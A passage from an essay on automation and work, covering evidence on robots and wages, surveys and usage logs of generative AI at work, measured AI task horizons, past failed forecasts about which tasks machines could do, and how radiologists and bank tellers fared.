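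Economists disagree about how much of the rise in wage inequality this explains. In *Don't Blame the Robots* (2013), Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt pointed out that middle-paid occupations had been shrinking as a share of employment since the 1950s, while American wage inequality began its long rise around 1979. That gap weakens the case that the first caused the second. Their objection concerns pay and doesn't challenge the evidence that the mix of jobs changed.

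### What robots did to jobs and wages

Robots allow a more direct test than computers, because industry bodies count them and they do a narrow set of tasks, mostly welding, painting, assembling and moving parts. Car plants use many robots and textile mills use few, so a town's exposure to robots depends on its industries. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. To avoid mistaking an American slump or boom for an effect of robots, they predicted each industry's robot use from robot use in the same industry in Europe.

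"Robots and Jobs", a 2020 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. If six in ten adults have jobs, a thousand workers come from a population of about 1,670, and 0.2% of that is 3.3 people. So each robot eliminated about three jobs, after counting any new ones. Local losses were about twice as large, because the national estimate includes the benefits of cheaper cars to buyers across the country. The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers between 1990 and 2007, which makes the total loss about 400,000 jobs. That is small for an economy of that size, but the losses were large for the towns where they were concentrated.

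Studies of other countries found milder effects. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) found that robots raised productivity across 17 rich countries without clearly reducing total employment, although low-skilled workers lost some of their share of hours. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth and colleagues, 2021) found that in Germany, which uses far more robots than the United States, new service jobs made up for the lost factory jobs. Many of the affected workers stayed with their employer and took on different tasks. Perhaps American firms used robots differently, or German institutions made it harder to dismiss people. The studies agree that robots took production tasks from people.

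In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo then asked how much of the change in American pay came from automation of every kind. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and birthplace. They estimated how many of each group's tasks machines had taken from how far the labour share had fallen in the industries where the group worked and how much the group specialised in routine jobs there. Groups that lost more tasks had worse wage growth, and this accounted for 50% to 70% of the changes in the American wage structure between 1980 and 2016. They estimated that automation cut real wages by 8.8% for men without a high school diploma and by 2.3% for women without one.

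Most earlier work had given automation a smaller role. The result depends on treating a falling labour share as a sign of automation, though weaker unions or more powerful employers can also lower it. The result held up when the authors tested several of these other explanations, but no data set directly records which tasks machines took from which workers.

### What people use AI for

Generative AI, which writes text and code or makes images on request, learns from examples, so there was little reason to expect it to stop at routine work. The best independent evidence on what people use it for at work, rather than what it can do in tests, comes from an American survey reported in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). The survey covered about 5,000 adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers saw a list of the ten most important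 tasks in their occupation and reported which ones they did and which ones AI regularly helped with.

By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Among people who do each task, use was highest for reading documents to gather technical information (61%), preparing research reports (61%), designing computer systems (60%) and analysing data for trends (58%). Nobody in the sample used AI to drive trucks to work sites, take specimens from patients or prepare treatment rooms, though some of these results may be based on as few as 20 people.

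Bick and colleagues call AI use at work "widespread but shallow". More than 40% of tasks have adoption rates above 20%, but only 2.8% have rates above 50%, and none reaches 70%. People with the same job title often differ in whether they use AI for the same task. Among workers who use AI, weekly hours of use have stayed flat since late 2024.

The other large source is the Anthropic Economic Index, for which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has its own AI sort samples of conversations by task. In the March edition (Anthropic, 2026), computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, although those occupations employ about 4% of American workers. In 49% of occupations, someone had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, but an occupation can meet that threshold even if few of its workers use Claude.

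Logs like these are a poor guide to how common AI is in a given job. Bick and colleagues note that a classifier has access to the conversation but usually not the user's occupation, so it labels both a lawyer's draft and a scientist's report as editing. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data fall under "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list that task. Claude's users are also unusual. In the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), more workers reported using AI to generate ideas, summarise or translate information and do administrative tasks than to write code.

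### Handing a task over, or getting help with it

The logs are more useful for studying how people work with AI. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation when the user hands over a task with little further input, or only passes back corrections. A conversation counts as augmentation when the user works through the task with Claude, checks work with it or learns from it. In the January edition of Anthropic (2026), the balance between the two on Claude.ai fluctuates.

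| Month | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% |

Augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026. The figures from three months after August had already shown that use was not moving steadily towards automation. These figures cover the chat service, where people go to talk. Automation was more common among companies that build Claude into their own software, and Anthropic classed 77% of that use as automation in September 2025. The share had fallen sharply by February 2026, when much of the traffic came from Claude Code, a tool that carries out programming jobs largely on its own.

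How much work people hand over also depends on the product they use. Anthropic (2026), the June edition, compares blog posts and articles that people made in its chat products with those made in Claude Code. The typical chat took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session had one human prompt. As people move from chatting to assigning work, the Claude.ai split will become less and less useful for measuring how much they delegate.

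Surveys show delegation that does not appear in the chat logs. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20% of 1,106 employed adults surveyed said AI now did at least one task they used to pass to a coworker or contractor. In a March 2026 Epoch AI poll, 27% of those who used AI at least as much for work as for personal matters said it had replaced some of their own tasks. A manager who has AI write the summaries she used to write herself has time for something else, but when she gives AI work she used to send to a freelancer, as Groh did with his transcriptionist's work, the freelancer loses the income and may not learn why.

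### Has the pattern reversed?

In the computer era, machines took work that followed rules and left expert judgement and hands-on service to people. AI is used most in expert work. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, 81% of computer programmers, 80% of chief executives and 80% of personal financial advisers use it at work, against 14% of janitors, 11% of fast-food and counter workers and 8% of receptionists. Anthropic matched each task on Claude.ai to the pay of the Americans who do it and got an average of $47.90 an hour in February 2026, well above the national average. The average was $49.30 in November, before many casual users arrived with questions about sport and the weather.

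The receptionists' 8% may understate automation, because a survey of workers can't count a task that no worker does any more. If software answers a company's phones, the receptionist who remains may never use AI, and the one who left is no longer counted as a receptionist. The survey also found that clerical workers use AI less than researchers had predicted from what it can do, possibly because of privacy rules or modest computer skills. In the business data, office and administrative tasks made up 13% of use in November 2025, three points more than in August. Anthropic takes this as a sign that firms are automating email, scheduling and document processing. So AI has extended automation to well-paid work without ending the automation of clerical work.

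In the best-paid work, people still do a good deal alongside the machine. Anthropic found that Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn in the highest-paid third of tasks as in the lowest-paid third, and that users took 1.53 times as many turns. It interprets this as a sign that Claude helps workers more than it replaces them. That may be right, but long exchanges could also mean that difficult tasks need more correcting, in which case better models would shorten them. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in concluding that its product helps workers.

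Which tasks AI takes from a job matters as much as how many. Anthropic examined what would remain of various occupations without the tasks people already do with Claude. Travel agents would lose the planning of complicated trips and keep ticketing and payments, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning about expertise, property managers' pay should hold up better than travel agents'. This prediction assumes that people stop doing a task altogether once AI can help with it, which so far they mostly have not. Employers may be adjusting in other ways. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies described few layoffs but less hiring.

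### What is left to hands

The old pattern holds best in physical work, largely because of cost. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, which take up 34% of all working hours. But most of these robots work only in limited settings, and they are cheaper than people for just 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

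Prices might fall faster now that AI can help to design and control robots, so the 40 years is more a baseline than a forecast. The same study found that the amount of physical work robots can't do has been shrinking by about 2% a year. At that rate, half of the work they can't do today would still be out of reach after 34 years. Today's robots could do most of the work in jobs such as driving and warehousing, but little of the work in nursing or general repair, even in a tightly controlled building.

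Between them, robots and language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT, could do about 80% of job tasks, measured by working time. The remaining tasks depend heavily on dealing with people or need physical skills that robots lack. Claude users gave similar answers when Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do. They most often named judgement and knowledge of the situation, and those with at least 15 years' experience were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people. These are the beliefs of people with jobs to protect, and 30% of those surveyed work in computing.

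The table sorts the main kinds of task by where they stood in late 2026. "Taken" means machines do most of that work in rich countries.

| Kind of task | State | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy lifting, digging and hauling | Taken | Operate the machines; work in awkward spaces |
| Growing and harvesting grain and cotton | Taken | Run and repair equipment; pick delicate fruit |
| Spinning and weaving | Taken | Tend the machines |
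| Calculation, filing and copying | Taken | Handle exceptions |
| Welding, painting and repetitive assembly | Taken in car plants, partly taken elsewhere | Fit parts that vary; set up and maintain robots |
| Routine customer service and office administration | Partly taken | Deal with unusual cases and upset customers |
| Programming, data analysis and report writing | Partly taken | Decide what is needed, check the result, answer for it |
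| Driving and warehouse work | Partly taken, mostly in limited settings | Most of it, because people are usually cheaper |
| Nursing care and general repair | Left | Nearly all of the hands-on work |
| Managing people and winning their trust | Left | Nearly all of it, with AI helping to prepare |

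## Whether tasks thought safe from machines stayed safe

In late 2026, people still do nearly all the hands-on work in nursing and general repair. Someone retraining for that work wants to know whether it will stay safe from automation for another thirty years. Experts have guessed before about which tasks machines would take over and which they would not, and some of those guesses are now old enough to check.

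In their 2003 paper on computers and routine work, Autor and colleagues listed truck driving, medical diagnosis, legal writing and persuasion among the tasks that computers could not take over. Two of them, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, argued in *The New Division of Labor* (2004) that a left turn across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it was hard to imagine anyone finding the rules a driver follows. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne expected machines to drive, but thought three obstacles would protect other work for at least a decade or two: handling objects in cluttered places, creativity and social skill.

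Other forecasters expected machines to advance faster than they did. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) cites that prediction alongside one Geoffrey Hinton made in 2016. Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

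| Prediction | What it held | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | Computer chess champion within 10 years | A computer beat the champion after 39 years |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do all human work within 20 years | Still not true after 61 years |
| Autor and colleagues, 2003 | Computers can't replace truck drivers | Driverless trucks run on a few routes; people drive nearly all the rest |
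| Autor and colleagues, 2003 | Computers help with legal writing but don't replace the writer | AI writes drafts; lawyers check and sign them |
| Autor and colleagues, 2003 | Computers help with diagnosis but don't replace the doctor | AI matches many doctors at reading some scans; doctors still decide |
| Levy and Murnane, 2004 | Nobody can program a left turn across traffic | Driverless taxis make them every day |
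| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Cluttered places hold machines back | Mostly still true |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Creativity holds machines back | No longer true of much writing and illustration |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Social skill holds machines back | Partly true: AI can persuade and answer customers, but people do most caring and managing |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI reads scans better than radiologists within 5 to 10 years | True of some kinds of reading |

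Machines tended to become able to do a task within about twenty years of people saying it was beyond them. They also tended to arrive later than people who expected them soon had predicted, decades later in Simon's case. Hinton's prediction about radiology came closest. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared, though demand for radiologists has gone up.

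A law student who was reassured by the 2003 list at age 22 is now 45. She has twenty years of her career left, and AI now drafts contracts. The economists wrote only that tasks like hers did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers, and they were right for most of the next two decades. But people choose careers based on lists like this one, and they can easily overlook the "(yet)".

### Rules that nobody wrote

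Autor and colleagues traced the computer back to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following holes in punched cards. A modern computer also carries out stored instructions, only much faster, so they reasoned that it couldn't do tasks that people couldn't explain, which is Polanyi's paradox again.

The argument wrongly assumes that a person has to write the instructions. A programmer can instead show a neural network thousands of pictures of handwritten digits, each labeled with the right answer. The network starts with random guesses. After each guess, a training program slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network to make the right answer a little more likely. After enough rounds, the network can read digits that weren't in its training data, though nobody has written down what makes a 7 a 7. The engineers can't explain how it does this, much as Polanyi observed that people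 can't explain some of their own skills.

Autor and colleagues gave reading the scrawled handwriting on a personal cheque as an example of a task that computers could not do by following rules. Five years earlier, *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), by Yann LeCun and colleagues, had described a commercial system built on neural networks that was already reading several million cheques a day, an exception to the economists' argument. The economists did mention neural networks in a footnote, accurately describing them as software under development that had played little part in the computer revolution so far.

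Driving followed the same pattern. In 2004, the year Levy and Murnane's book came out, the Pentagon's research agency held a race for driverless vehicles across 150 miles of desert, and the best entry covered about seven. The next year, five vehicles finished a course of similar length. The winner's software had learned to recognize drivable ground from data, including examples of human driving.

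Frey and Osborne knew all this and based their forecast on machine learning, but they still misjudged creativity. They thought the main obstacle was stating what makes a poem or a picture good clearly enough for a program to use, which again assumed that machines need explicit rules. Models trained on billions of sentences and images learned a workable sense of what people like without anyone stating it.

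Their ranking of occupations looks odd as a result. They gave mathematicians about a 5% chance of being automatable and restaurant cooks 96%. Thirteen years later, AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while restaurants still employ cooks. The comparison is a bit unfair, because their figures were for whole occupations, and mathematicians still have jobs. But a student choosing between the two occupations would have learned very little from the list about which tasks machines would be able to do first.

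### Answers that a program can check

Machine learning needs either examples or some way to score an attempt. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times and a training program strengthens whatever led to success. This is easiest when another program can check the result, as with a mathematical proof or code that must pass tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how much harder the method is to apply when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new direction for research.

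AI has advanced very fast in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results from an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimisation problems. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three of the release's manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Lean rejects proofs with sign errors, so people don't have to look for them in results that have a formal version.

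Checkability does not explain everything in OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often the company's coding agents finish, without human help, the work that its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates.

| Work handed to agents | March 2026 | October 2026 |
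|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing the code that runs finished models | – | 25% (August to mid-October) |

Agents succeeded only a quarter of the time when working on the code that runs finished models, even though that code is easy to test and time. They did far better at watching training runs for trouble, which sounds like it takes more judgement. Perhaps researchers set a higher bar for code that millions of people will use, where a small slowdown is expensive. Even within one company and one kind of job, it is hard to guess from a task's description how well agents will do it.

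The improvement since March could also have come from better agents or from a change in the tasks researchers hand over, as OpenAI cautions. If researchers learned to stop giving agents hopeless tasks, the rate would rise even if the agents hadn't changed. Probably both happened, and we can't separate their effects using these figures.

### How long a project AI can finish

A job usually involves projects that go on for days, where a mistake on Monday causes trouble on Thursday. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a project AI can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled engineers to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

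chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and k sets how quickly the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so METR calls h the 50% time horizon. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's first paper on this, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth since then has surprised people who study it professionally. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January forecast for the best model at the end of 2026. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with only a 20% chance of more than about 40. By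 March, Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 12 hours, and she already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

In November METR published an update with much longer tasks added to the test, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old pace. If a working week is 40 hours, the result is around the top of Cotra's range, with more than a month to spare. The comparison is loose because the set of tasks changed and the estimates for long tasks are noisy. Even the 12-hour figure had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

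METR's results don't mean that AI can now do any worker's week of work. METR compares AI with people who are new to a project, such as new hires or contractors, and someone who knows the project would be quicker. Almost all the tasks in its original test are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also have clear instructions and an automatic test of success, which few jobs have. When METR judged the agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, performance dropped substantially.

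In its November update, METR tried to measure some of what the old test left out. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored them and found none useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests are narrow, and METR's staff presumably have high standards for ideas in their own speciality, but it is still striking that models able to do a week of programming didn't design a single useful evaluation.

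Other recent work reached similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks drawn from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found that such research is still hard for the best agents, though its authors call the result tentative and acknowledge that they are known for taking one side in the debate over how fast AI will improve. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and found a substantial improvement on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

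Two tests published within weeks of each other in autumn 2025 show how much estimates of AI's abilities depend on what counts as a task, though their scores are now out of date. OpenAI's GDPval gave models and experienced professionals the same briefs and files, drawn from 44 occupations. Other professionals compared the results without knowing who had made them, and rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human's in just under half of cases. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, used whole freelance projects, such as a small game or an architectural design, and measured how often a client would accept the result. The best agent's work met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

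### Persuading people and looking after them

In 2003 Autor and colleagues wrote that very few computer technologies could "form persuasive arguments". They quoted the computer scientist Patrick Winston, who had complained that language programs failed on idioms and metaphors. These are no longer an obstacle. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate an opponent online, either a person or GPT-4, a 2023 AI model. When the AI had a few facts about the other person, such as age and education, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. These were short debates between strangers, whereas selling a house or talking a teenager out of leaving school takes longer and depends on trust.

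Klarna, a Swedish payments company, put this kind of ability to use in customer support. In 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In 2025 its chief executive said that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered, and it started hiring people again. One firm's reversal is weak evidence, and newer models would do better. But most customers may have been easy to answer. The rest have unusual problems or are angry, and they probably need a good answer most.

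Machines can now do some of the work that requires social skill, one of Frey and Osborne's three obstacles to automation. They can hold a conversation, but people still do the parts that depend on knowing someone for years or being answerable to them.

### Roads, warehouses and kitchens

Driving is physical work, but little of it involves handling objects. A car has few controls, the road has markings, and nearly all the difficulty lies in predicting what other people will do. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and had extended it to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by 2025. Driverless lorries began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston that year. The public could first buy driverless rides 16 years after Levy and Murnane's book presented the left turn as hard to automate.

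Warehouses took a different approach, changing the environment to suit the robots. Simon remarked in 1960 that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility (cited in a footnote in Autor and colleagues). For example, a robot that can't cope with a messy room may manage in a tidy one. Amazon said in 2025 that it had put a million robots to work. Many of them carry whole shelves to a person standing still, so the robot needs only a flat floor and the person does the picking.

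Nobody can rearrange a kitchen where people live, or the crawl space under an old house, to suit a machine, because working around the clutter is part of the job. Of the obstacles to automation on Frey and Osborne's list, cluttered workspaces have held up best, and working in them is also one of Moravec's peaks.

Konrad Körding, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, a labour economist, give a reason in *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* to expect physical work to stay safe for a while longer. They divide the economy into work that only involves information and work that needs bodies and machinery, and they think AI may be taking over the first kind quickly. But extra intelligence helps a factory or a hospital less and less if the physical side stays the same, just as a batter with an infinitely clever brain would still miss some balls because arms have a limited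 reach. Manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take about two years to build, however good the plans are.

In their model, moving up into physical work may not protect workers' wages. At first, cheap AI makes physical work more valuable, as when better planning keeps a restaurant's cooks busy. Later, wages can fall as displaced office workers crowd in and share a limited supply of equipment. Whether they do depends on how readily customers accept virtual services in place of physical ones, which the two think economists should measure. A good long-run objection is that AI will design better robots, but someone still has to build those robots and the factories that make them.

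### Able, reliable and cheap

Much of the disagreement about whether a task is still safe from machines comes from confusing three thresholds: whether a machine has shown it can do the task, whether it does so reliably enough that a sensible person would leave it unsupervised, and whether it does so more cheaply than a person would. Simon and Hinton were talking about ability, which is also what benchmarks mostly measure, but workers lose tasks when machines cross all three thresholds.

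AI agents can sometimes complete much longer tasks than they can complete reliably. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it estimated that the agent would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about 14.5 hours, a figure it later revised downwards. The estimate for an 80% success rate was about one hour. The curve implied by those two figures suggests the agent would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks that take a person about a quarter of an hour. METR doesn't publish an estimate for 99%, because that would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

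A model with a 50% success rate overall can still be reliable on some tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who can learn which tasks it does reliably can hand those over straight away. A machine can therefore take some tasks from people long before its average success rate is high.

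How reliable is reliable enough depends on what a failure costs. Suppose that a failed attempt is merely a nuisance, because someone checks the work and does it again by hand. Let a person's time for the task cost H, the AI's attempt cost A and the check cost C, and let p be the AI's chance of success. Handing the task over costs A + C + (1 − p)H on average, so it pays when

A + C < p × H

In this example, a three-hour task is done by someone who costs $50 an hour, so H is $150. The attempt costs $10, and the hour spent checking it costs $50. The success rates are OpenAI's, and the prices are made up.

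| Chance of success | Average cost with AI | Compared with $150 by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (2-to-4-hour tasks in March) | $175.50 | $25.50 worse |
| 46% (2-to-4-hour tasks in October) | $141 | $9 better |
| 79% (watching training runs) | $91.50 | $58.50 better |

The break-even point is 40%. In this example, the firm would have done the task by hand in March and given it to AI in October. The price of the AI didn't change between those months, so no one could have predicted the switch from prices alone.

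Checking matters even more than it appears from the table. If a program could check the result for free, the break-even chance of success would fall from 40% to about 7%, and an agent that failed nine times out of ten would still be worth using. Checkable answers therefore expose a task to automation in two ways, by making it easier to train machines on and by letting firms tolerate far more failure.

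A machine that usually succeeds is much less useful when nobody catches its failures. Lawyers have filed briefs citing cases that an AI model had invented, and judges have fined them for it. About one person dies for every 80 million miles driven on American roads, so a car that drove perfectly for 99.9% of its miles would be far too dangerous. The need for such high reliability probably explains most of the gap between the desert race of 2005 and the first public driverless taxis in 2020. Cars could drive themselves fairly early, and engineers spent much of the next fifteen years on rare events.

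Cost also limits automation of many of the remaining tasks. Anthropic's study estimated that people are still cheaper for nearly all the physical tasks that robots can do. The cost of AI for desk work is easier to overlook. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, or about $600,000 over a working year, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 a day. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and its researchers are expensive to employ, so the spending may be worthwhile. The Rundown AI reports that in a survey of 101 people, which asked a hypothetical question, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Few employers could afford to spend as much on AI for an accounts clerk as these researchers use.

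### When experts expect the rest

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, when AI would outdo professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026).

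Those dates are close to 2048, when Moravec expected machines to match people at everything, including cooking and plumbing. But the Institute's question leaves out physical work, so full automation would presumably come later. It also covers only ability, and making the machines reliable and cheap enough to use could take a good deal longer.

In other ways the question sets a very high bar. AI has to beat the top tenth of professionals at every such occupation, so falling short in just one delays the date. Most workers aren't in the top tenth, and a firm doesn't wait for AI to master tax law before using it for payroll. A forecast of 2050 therefore doesn't mean that a 25-year-old bookkeeper's job is safe until she is nearly 50.

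It is hard to know how much to trust the forecast dates. Simon was confident, but his date was far too early, while Cotra, who was close to the data, thought within two months that her forecast had been too slow. The two errors may be compatible, because people seem to expect machines to do everything sooner than they will, but to do the next thing later than they will. The panel also answered before the autumn's results in mathematics, so some of its members might now answer differently.

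### How fast, and in what order

The "move up market" argument holds only if tasks that look safe stay safe for about the length of a working life. Machines learned to do tasks on the 2003 list sooner than that. They could make the left turn within 16 years and draft a passable legal document in about 20. They could do creative work roughly ten years after Frey and Osborne named creativity as hard to automate. But people still do most of the work on the list after 23 years, and who does the work matters more for pay than what machines can do. They drive most trucks, make most diagnoses and sign the briefs.

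Whether that continues depends on how long a task takes to get from the first threshold to the last. Driverless taxis are still spreading one city at a time, because each new car costs money and mistakes can kill people. Once a model can reconcile accounts, its maker can immediately sell it to every firm in the country. Customers, managers and regulators will slow adoption, but the gap is likely to be much shorter for desk work because nobody has to build a fleet.

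Moravec's landscape has matched the order of automation better than Frey and Osborne's ranking, since machines mastered chess before driving and mathematics before cooking. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* roughly estimates the delay by assuming that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute to replace as an hour of thinking. If compute grows by about 22% a year, machines take over the thinking after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. These figures are only illustrations and depend heavily on how fast compute grows. If it doubled every year, they would be about 3 years and 27.

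The failed predictions are weak evidence that no task is safe. Machines became able to handle handwriting, diagnosis, legal writing and much of driving for the same reason, that they began to learn from examples, so these cases are closer to one event than to four. Whether hands-on nursing follows depends on whether the same method works where examples are scarce and the answers are hard to score, and success at reading cheques doesn't settle that. The sample is also biased, because people remember the predictions that failed. A correct prediction in 1980 that machines wouldn't be cutting hair by now would get little attention. Tests of machine ability also don't show whether a task is safe when the buyer wants a person to do it.

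People who now say that machines lack judgement are also in a weak position, because "judgement" in 2026, much like "non-routine" in 2003, describes what the current method does badly. It could suddenly stop being a barrier if somebody finds a way to train machines on results that take months to arrive and that no program can score. Anyone planning a career that depends on judgement might look for a small system, like LeCun's cheque reader, that is already doing in one part of the field what machines supposedly can't.

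## Why losing tasks has not always meant losing jobs

A worker who loses a task to a machine often keeps the job and takes on harder tasks within it. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, have been doing this since soon after Hinton forecast in 2016 that AI would outperform them.

### Radiologists

Mousa explains in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that most AI tools in radiology answer one question about one kind of image, such as whether a chest scan shows lung nodules. Others move urgent scans to the top of the queue or draft reports. A radiologist would need dozens of tools to cover even a modest part of a day's scans. About 60% of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which make up a minority of radiologists' work. Accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on images from a hospital that did not supply the training data. Models that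 look for many conditions at once may ease these limits.

Radiologists also spend less of their time reading scans than outsiders tend to assume. Researchers who followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, and the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching, and deciding which scan a patient needed. A reader of Mousa's essay objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read images, which makes AI a much bigger threat to them.

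Demand for radiologists has grown since 2016. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025, when average pay was $571,000. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that employment of radiologists will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, against 3% for all occupations. Chicago Booth Review reports that some hospitals and imaging centres have backlogs of more than a month. But an ageing population needs more scans with or without AI, and by one estimate only 48% of radiologists used AI in 2024, so this growth is weak evidence of how widespread use would affect demand for radiologists.

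Hospitals' switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s is a better test, because it made radiologists much faster. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. Doctors got results in about half the time and ordered more scans, and imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

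### Bank tellers

The first American cash machine opened at a Chemical Bank branch on Long Island in 1969. The country had about 100,000 of them by 1990 and about 400,000 by 2015, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). The number of bank tellers also rose, from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to the Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*.

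80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* explains how this happened. The average branch went from 21 tellers to 13, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time talking to customers. At 13 tellers per branch, banks needed about 60% more branches to employ as many tellers as before. Banks also opened more because state governments and Congress were lifting legal limits on branches in those years.

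The number of teller jobs then fell to 339,200 in 2025, more than two-fifths below the 2010 figure, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, which projects a further fall of 13% by 2035. *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) attributes the fall in teller jobs to smartphones. Cash machines took over one of the tasks that brought customers into a branch, but people who deposit cheques and move money by phone rarely need to visit at all, so tellers lose both the cash handling and the conversations with customers.

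Someone who became a bank teller at 22 in 1970 could have retired at 62 before the decline in teller jobs did much damage, but someone who started in 2008 joined when the number of jobs was at its peak. Both had the same tasks and could have read the same reassuring history of cash machines.

### When every task has to go well

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a theory of production named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When one bad step can ruin a product, its value depends on the qualities of all the steps multiplied together:

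Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

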